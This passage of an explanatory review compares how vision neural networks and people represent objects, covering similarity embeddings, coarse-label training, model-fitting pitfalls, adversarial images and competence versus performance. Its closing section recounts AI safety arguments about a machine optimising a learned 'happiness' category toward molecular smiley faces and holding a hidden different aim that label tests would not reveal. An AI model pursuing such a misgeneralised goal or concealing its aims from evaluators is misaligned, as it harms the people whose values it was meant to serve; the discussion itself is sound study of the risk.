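Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for such differences using VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier. They computed 20 million odd-one-out choices from its features and built a map from them in the same way as from people's choices. The network's map had 70 dimensions and the people's had 68. Two experts who didn't know which map each dimension came from then judged whether it was mainly about meaning, such as being food, or about appearance, such as being round or green.

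Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while many more of VGG-16's were about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did. CLIP, which learned from captions, relied on appearance less than VGG-16 but still more than people did.

Many of VGG-16's dimensions still seemed easy to name, and the usual checks supported the names. Heatmaps highlighted the expected parts of a picture, images generated to maximise a dimension matched its name, and changing an object's colour or shape mostly had the predicted effect. But when the researchers compared the network's dimensions with people's, picture by picture, they found that the names fitted only loosely, as they do for the features that sparse autoencoders find. On the network's "animal" dimension, some animals scored very low, while cages and mesh scored high. Its "string" dimension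 included things that aren't like string, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and recorded how the choice probabilities changed, to find out which dimensions decided each choice. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network picked the same object based on different dimensions. Semantic dimensions also influenced people's choices even more than their number would suggest.

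This shows that a network's features can group objects much as people do without representing the same properties. It doesn't establish that people recognise objects mainly by meaning, because a person who compares a lizard with a dog has already recognised both, and may have done so from their appearance.

Language models may have dimensions closer to people's. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models, some of which also accept images. The resulting maps of the same 1,854 objects had 66 dimensions, which people could interpret. The maps also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. The researchers conclude that the models' representations are fundamentally similar to people's, though not identical.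 Given the VGG-16 results, easily named dimensions are weak evidence for this, and the match with brain activity is better evidence.

A model can match human groupings of objects fairly well without being trained on pictures. According to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), models trained only to predict text develop object representations that predict people's similarity judgments and brain activity. People's writing must therefore contain much of what they know about which things belong together. A model that groups objects as people do may have learned to do so from text, and may still use very different features from people to recognise those objects in photographs.

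### Training on eight categories

The retrained networks improved most on broad distinctions, which networks learn little about from ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner tried teaching only broad distinctions. They took the features that an existing network, such as CLIP, computes for ImageNet's photographs and found the direction in which those features vary most. They split the photographs at the midpoint of that direction to make two classes, and split them again along the next two directions to make eight. They then trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into these classes, varying only the number of classes.

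A network trained on just eight classes matched people's similarities between objects better than the same network trained on 1,000 categories. It also did better than every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a recent network that learns without labels. The advantage over 1,000-category training held for 82% of the 1,854 objects and for several network designs. It held even when the eight-class network was trained on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the full set.

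Classes taken from CLIP could reflect what CLIP learned from captions. To rule this out, the researchers also made eight classes by hand from three questions: whether the object is natural or artificial, whether it fits in the hands, and whether it belongs indoors or outdoors. A network trained on these classes did slightly worse than the one trained on CLIP's classes, but it still matched people's judgments better than the network trained on 1,000 categories. The classes do have to be meaningful, because networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values resembled the brain less than an untrained network did.

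The measure probably favours broad training. It compares similarities across all pairs of the 1,854 objects, and most pairs are of very different things, such as a lizard and a lorry. A network can therefore score well by getting the broad groups right, even if it judges similarities among animals quite differently from a person. Mehta and Bonner agree that recognising particular kinds of object takes more than eight classes, and they suggest teaching broad distinctions first and narrow ones later. The result is still surprising, because a label with eight possible values carries only three bits of information, yet training on such labels produced more human-like groups than training on far more detailed ones.

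### When the best fit is the wrong model

In many comparisons between networks and people, researchers first adjust the network's features to fit people's choices. In the invented example, this adjustment made the model that gave too much weight to green indistinguishable from people. It could have done the same for a model that gave too much weight to food. Real adjustments are far more flexible. For a network with 2,048 features per picture, the adjustment uses a table of about 4.2 million adjustable numbers, nearly as many as there are human choices to fit.

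Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such comparisons can identify the right model when the answer is known. They adjusted 20 networks to fit people's choices, then used one of them to generate artificial choices that varied as much as people's do. Next, they adjusted all 20 from scratch to fit the artificial choices. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict new ones best.

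The method picked the right network less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Its mistakes followed a pattern, as it often picked one version of CLIP when another network had produced the data. Adding ten more networks lowered the success rate to about 70%. The method couldn't reliably tell even whether the source was a convolutional network or a transformer. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

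This may be partly because networks already have a lot in common. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in varied networks and found some that recur across designs and training goals. If two networks share the dimensions that matter for a task, adjusting their weights can make them nearly interchangeable.

This weakens any claim that the best-fitting network works most like a person, and little can be concluded from small differences among the leading models in Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 comparison. Their main findings are more secure, because model size and ImageNet accuracy also mattered little before any adjustment. The eight-class result doesn't depend on adjustment either, because Mehta and Bonner compared the similarities without adjusting them. They did choose which layer of each network to use, but they made that choice on separate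 objects. The retrained students were meant to agree with people, and the tests show that they do, whatever the reason.

Without any adjustment, networks predict people's choices much less well. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing pictures on which the models disagree, or limiting how far an adjustment can go. Their simulations cover only odd-one-out choices, so they don't show how serious the problem is for brain recordings.

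### Better at naming, worse at matching the brain

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that neural networks now match the brain less well as they become more accurate, reversing an earlier trend that many researchers expected to continue. They looked at how well networks predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best ones explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the predictions got worse.

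A second set of monkey recordings showed a similar change in trend. Of several hundred networks, 111 were about as accurate as people on a corrected version of ImageNet, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019. The third comparison used an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the important regions that best matched people's, and more accurate networks matched people less well. Some of these more accurate networks relied on backgrounds or watermarks, much as the old horse classifier relied on a source tag.

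The first comparison involves fitting each network's features to the neurons and keeping its best layer, so some of the concerns about flexible fitting may apply. The choice of layer can matter. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that every convolutional network matched people best in its last layer, while transformers trained on pictures and text did so in their middle layers. But it isn't obvious why flexible fitting would make accurate networks look worse, and the comparison with the regions people marked doesn't involve fitting.

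Matching the responses of monkeys' neurons is also a different test from matching people's similarity judgments. A model that has learned from captions that a crown belongs with a throne may match people's judgments better without matching the monkeys' neural responses any better.

The reversal suggests that getting better at naming photographs will not by itself make neural networks' vision like people's, but it doesn't mean the networks have reached a limit. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify ImageNet photographs while relying on regions that people had marked, and this significantly improved the match with monkeys' neurons. Mehta and Bonner's eight-class networks matched recordings from people's and monkeys' later visual areas at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 categories. Retraining on human similarity also made networks more human-like and more accurate on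 several hard tests, so human-likeness and accuracy don't have to conflict.

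## What can a misclassification show about a learned concept?

Scores for accuracy, shared errors and similarity all average over many pictures. People often draw a bigger conclusion from one strange mistake, such as a "face" box around an electrical socket. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The system labels this socket a face.
2. Nobody who has the concept of a face would do that.
3. So the system lacks the concept of a face.

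As it stands, this argument proves too much, because it would also imply that someone who takes a tree stump for a dog at dusk lacks the concept of a dog. Step 2 is false unless it adds "under the same conditions". People usually look at the socket in good light, for as long as they like, and describe it in any words they choose, whereas a detector is limited to one box, one label and a threshold that someone else picked. Step 1 may also be weaker than it seems, because the label could record a mere resemblance. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a system that had the concept would have shown it in this test.

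### Knowing something and showing it

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) questions that last assumption, using a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so they apparently know that things fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well. The distinction can also help confirm that a difference in performance reflects a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which suggests that the chimpanzee's vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle.

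Firestone recommends three ways to make tests of people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by blurring its input as the eye does, give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels, or use different materials for each if the same ones would favour one side. In one such case, people recognised small crops of photographs almost perfectly down to a certain size and then suddenly failed, while networks got gradually worse on the same crops. But the crops came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues chose crops to suit the networks, the networks failed just as suddenly.

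Firestone also uses this distinction to explain why networks follow texture. Networks trained on repainted ImageNet photographs followed shape, so on this account the others could have done so too, but their training didn't require it. This example seems weaker, because nobody taught the babies about gravity before the puppet show, whereas the shape-following network had learned from different pictures. Its success shows that a network of that design can learn to follow shape, but not that the texture-following network had already learned the shapes.

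In Firestone's view, one failure survives all three adjustments. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine networks on simple drawings of abstract shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Differences in visual acuity can't explain this, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the underlying competence. They are old designs, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But a failure on a whole class of pictures that persists after researchers have ruled out the obvious alternative explanations is far better evidence of a missing concept than a single error like the socket.

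### Guessing the machine's label

When people have to choose from a machine's labels, they agree with some of its strangest ones. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) collected images that computers had built or altered to fool networks, including 48 regular patterns that AlexNet confidently labels as objects. Groups of about 200 people guessed which label the machine had given each image. In the simplest version, they chose between AlexNet's label for a pattern and a random label from another pattern, and they picked the label AlexNet had given that pattern 74% of the time.

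Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed how much this shows. For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone had reported the share of people who beat chance. Dujmović and colleagues went back to the same data and worked out how often people actually matched the machine:

| Images | Choice | People who beat chance | Average match | Chance |
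|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

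The gap between the columns is widest with 48 labels, where anyone who matched AlexNet on two or more of the 48 patterns counted as beating chance, as did half of those who matched it on one. By this rule, 45% of people would count as agreeing with the machine if they chose labels at random. When Zhou and Firestone asked people what each picture was, without mentioning a machine, the average match was again 10%. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched AlexNet on even half of the patterns.

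Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the random alternative labels with more plausible ones. For a pattern containing a glowing orange curve, which the network labels "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit an orange curve about as well. Across ten patterns, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, down from 49.8% with random alternatives and close to the 25% expected from guessing. People could evidently see that the pattern had something in common with a volcano, but the network was over 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 ImageNet labels to choose from.

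The result also depended on the image. Some patterns for "penguin" and other categories matched people's expectations well, but other patterns for the same categories matched them less often than chance. On a new set of static images made by another method, people performed at chance on every image.

Random alternative labels raise agreement between people and the machine because they are easy to reject, whereas Dujmović and colleagues chose alternatives that are hard to reject, which lowers it. A 10% match with 48 labels is still about five times chance. Step 2 seems to fail for some of these images, because people who have the concept do choose the machine's label when given the machine's options. It holds for others, such as the new static images.

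Zhou and Firestone suggest why the labels seem so odd even when people can guess them. People distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it looks to be one. A network with a fixed list of labels can't express this difference, and neither could the people in the experiment.

That excuse doesn't apply to models that generate text, since they can output that a socket looks like a face but isn't one. Researchers could use separate questions to test whether a model finds that an object resembles a face and whether it classifies the object as one. Chen and colleagues' tests did not do this.

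### Small changes that sway people slightly

The images in those experiments look strange to everyone. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested something harder to believe, that people would also respond to alterations that look like harmless noise on an ordinary photograph. To find alterations that would still work after the eye's blur, they put a filter that imitates this blur in front of ten ImageNet networks. They then searched for changes that would make the networks mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, or broccoli for cabbage, and the reverse. Brightness values could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which people can notice but which doesn't hide the object.

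Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and pressed one of two buttons. For some pictures, the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it. An upside-down alteration degrades the picture about as much as an upright one but has little effect on networks.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results for this design, also with 38 people. The team includes everyone from the earlier study. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) when the alteration was the right way up, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Firestone's description of people classifying the altered cat as a dog makes the effect sound larger than this. Dujmović and colleagues call the effect small because people's accuracy fell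 by less than ten points, while networks changed their answers with high confidence.

The alteration might also have caused the extra errors simply by covering some detail that separates cats from dogs. When people could look at cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they still made more errors with the alteration the right way up (13.5%, compared with 8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that covered detail could account for some of the effect.

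They designed three further experiments to avoid this problem. People saw two copies of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the copy that looked more like a named category. The alterations were much smaller, at 2 to 16 steps. In the most informative version, the photograph might show a bowl of fruit, with one copy altered so that networks classify it as a cat and the other so that they classify it as a truck. The photograph shows neither a cat nor a truck, so covering up the fruit gives people no reason to prefer one copy to the other.

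Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment. In this version, their choices matched the networks' 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. If 100 people had to choose the more catlike bowl of fruit, for example, about 56 would choose the "cat" copy. This bias toward the networks' choice was the same size when the second copy had a mirrored alteration, and 3 to 5 points when the two alterations made the true category stronger or weaker. The bias grew with the size of the alteration.

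That is good evidence that people register some of what the networks respond to. It doesn't necessarily show that people share the networks' mistake, because the experiments measure only resemblance, and someone who finds one bowl of fruit slightly more catlike than another hasn't called either of them a cat. The alteration also affects people much less. It shifts their choices by a few points, and only when they must choose between near-identical pictures, while for a network it overrides everything else in the picture.

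### Patterns, noise and by-products

An alteration that means almost nothing to people may still contain information that helps a network classify images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues found that a network trained only on altered pictures with seemingly wrong labels could label ordinary photographs correctly. Wallace objected that those labels came from a network that had itself learned from correct ones, so its knowledge could have leaked to the new network. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that it could have done so only through the features that people don't see. In Communications of the ACM, Ilyas describes the result as a sign of "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

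Buckner, a philosopher, argued in 2020 that researchers had been considering too few explanations for misclassifications. The network may be responding to random noise in its training pictures, or to a real pattern that people can't see, just as some animals with four kinds of colour receptor see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people miss. Or the feature may be an artefact, a regular by-product of the way the network processes pictures. An artefact can be informative to someone who knows its cause. For example, a passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch, and a person who knows why can use the drop to work out the train's speed, while others will wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed.

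The argument about the missing concept depends on what the network relies on. If it relies on noise, it has learned something false about dogs. If it relies on a real pattern, it has learned something about pictures of dogs that people don't know, and "it doesn't know what dogs look like" would be the wrong diagnosis. Its label for an altered photograph would still be wrong, because the photograph still shows a dog. If it relies on an artefact, the conclusion depends on whether the artefact remains connected with dogs when the pictures change.

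Buckner proposes distinguishing patterns from artefacts by training networks of many designs on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be a by-product of any one design. The evidence so far is mixed, since adversarial examples often fool several networks, while metamers usually fool only one.

Buckner also asks why human features should be the standard at all. The philosopher Quine's answer was that evolution shaped people to notice features that helped them survive. This gives people a reason to trust those features in everyday life, but Quine expected mature sciences to replace many of them. A feature nobody can see may be a better guide to how a protein folds. The human standard is harder to reject when the question is whether a network has the *human* concept of a face, because the network then has to match what people count as a face.

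People don't always meet that standard either. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated view of human ability. Step 2 makes this mistake easy, because "nobody would do that" usually describes an attentive adult with a clear view.

### Good scores from a different mechanism

Correct answers can mislead as well as errors. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that models with high scores for similarity to people often work differently from them. Similarly, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work by entirely different mechanisms.

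In one study, researchers trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels whose position indicated the category, and the network learned to use the patch. They then compared the similarities between objects in the network with those in recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. For some arrangements of the patches, the network matched the recordings as well as a network trained on unaltered photographs did, so a researcher could not have told from that score alone that it was using the patch.

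Bowers and colleagues want tests that change one thing at a time, as experiments in psychology do. In one such test, people and networks learned a set of figures made of joined lines. When one line moved from above its neighbour to below it, people saw a different object and rarely confused it with the original. They often confused the original with a figure in which two lines had moved further but kept the same relations to the rest. Networks mistook both altered figures for the original, even after training on such relations. In another test, networks did worse on a silhouette of a camel with a jagged outline than on one with its parts rearranged, while people did worse on the rearranged one.

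Another of their examples bears on Firestone's account of texture. Networks that had learned to favour shape by training on repainted pictures then learned new objects, which they could identify by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. The networks used the colour, while people used the shape. The earlier training seems to have changed how those networks classified familiar objects without giving them a general bias towards shape.

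Errors in these experiments support a firmer conclusion than the box on the socket does, because the researchers know what they changed. If a network repeatedly accepts figures in which one relation is wrong, its learned category doesn't depend on that relation, at least for figures of this kind. This shows that the network ignores a relation people use, which is a narrower conclusion than that it lacks the concept.

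In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, one of the replies printed alongside the article, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) agree that many of the differences are real but call them "a snapshot in time". Earlier networks failed on distorted pictures and relied on texture, but some newer ones do neither. Wichmann and colleagues add that nobody has shown that networks can't, in principle, overcome the remaining problems, and that for many of the tasks Bowers and colleagues list, no other model that takes pictures as input succeeds either.

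In another reply printed with Bowers and colleagues' article, Yovel and Abudarham give an example in the networks' favour. Turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder for people to recognise but affects other objects less. Networks show the same effect, but older hand-built models did not. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses. On that view, a failure counts against one particular network.

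In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues deny wanting to abandon deep neural networks and agree that they will play an important part in modelling human vision. They still disagree with their critics about how to measure the correspondence between networks and human vision, and about what models are for.

Wichmann and colleagues are right that a failure in an older network doesn't show what later networks have learned. But much of the progress they cite is better scores, and the original complaint was about inferring mechanisms from scores. Shape bias is a partial exception because it comes from a controlled comparison, but even that score can rise for a trivial reason, as Imagen's did.

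### Smiling faces as a goal

The systems discussed so far only label what is in an image. AI safety researchers have long disputed what might happen if a machine acted on a learned category. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using the result to define what more capable machines value. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, if those fit the learned category as well as happy people do.

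Hibbard replied that a machine that powerful would recognise expressions better than people can, and that a molecular smiley wouldn't fool even a person. Yudkowsky answered that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine which category it has learned. In the training pictures, every happy person also has a smile-shaped mouth, so "happy person" and "smile shape" fit the examples equally well. The pictures included no molecular smiley, which would have distinguished the two categories.

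A hard negative, such as a smiley labelled "not happy", would help here, but somebody has to think of each kind of hard negative beforehand. Hein and colleagues' small-scale results give this worry some support, since their networks learned to give low-confidence predictions for noise but not for unfamiliar objects.

Katja Grace argues the opposite in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), using faces as her example. Human faces are complicated, and a picture of one is bad if the nose is missing. Yet image generators produce convincing faces with noses, although nobody wrote down a definition of a face for them. Learning from examples evidently captures much that people would forget to specify. If machines can learn faces this well, they might learn what people value similarly well, with errors no worse than the differences between people's values.

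The usual answer is that a generator draws typical examples, while a machine with a goal searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose that one arrangement of matter in ten million scores higher than any real smiling face without being a face. Someone who draws a thousand arrangements at random has about a 0.01% chance of finding one. A search through ten billion will find about a thousand, and the highest-scoring result is bound to be one of them.

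Such searches have worked on real classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues found their patterns by searching for images that AlexNet scored highly, and AlexNet was a good classifier for its day on the pictures people normally gave it.

This answer matters less if machines search less intensively. Grace also doubts that advanced systems will single-mindedly maximise anything, and a machine that chose among ordinary options would seldom encounter the rare exceptions. However, restricting the search to realistic pictures is only a partial safeguard, because the beads mistaken for a leopard in the DASH project were in real photographs.

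Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put little weight on misrecognition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a very capable machine to understand what people mean by happiness, but fear that training will give it a different aim. Accurate classifiers might still help people notice what such a machine was doing. But the machine could label every smile correctly and still prefer molecular smiley faces, so testing its labels would not reveal that preference.
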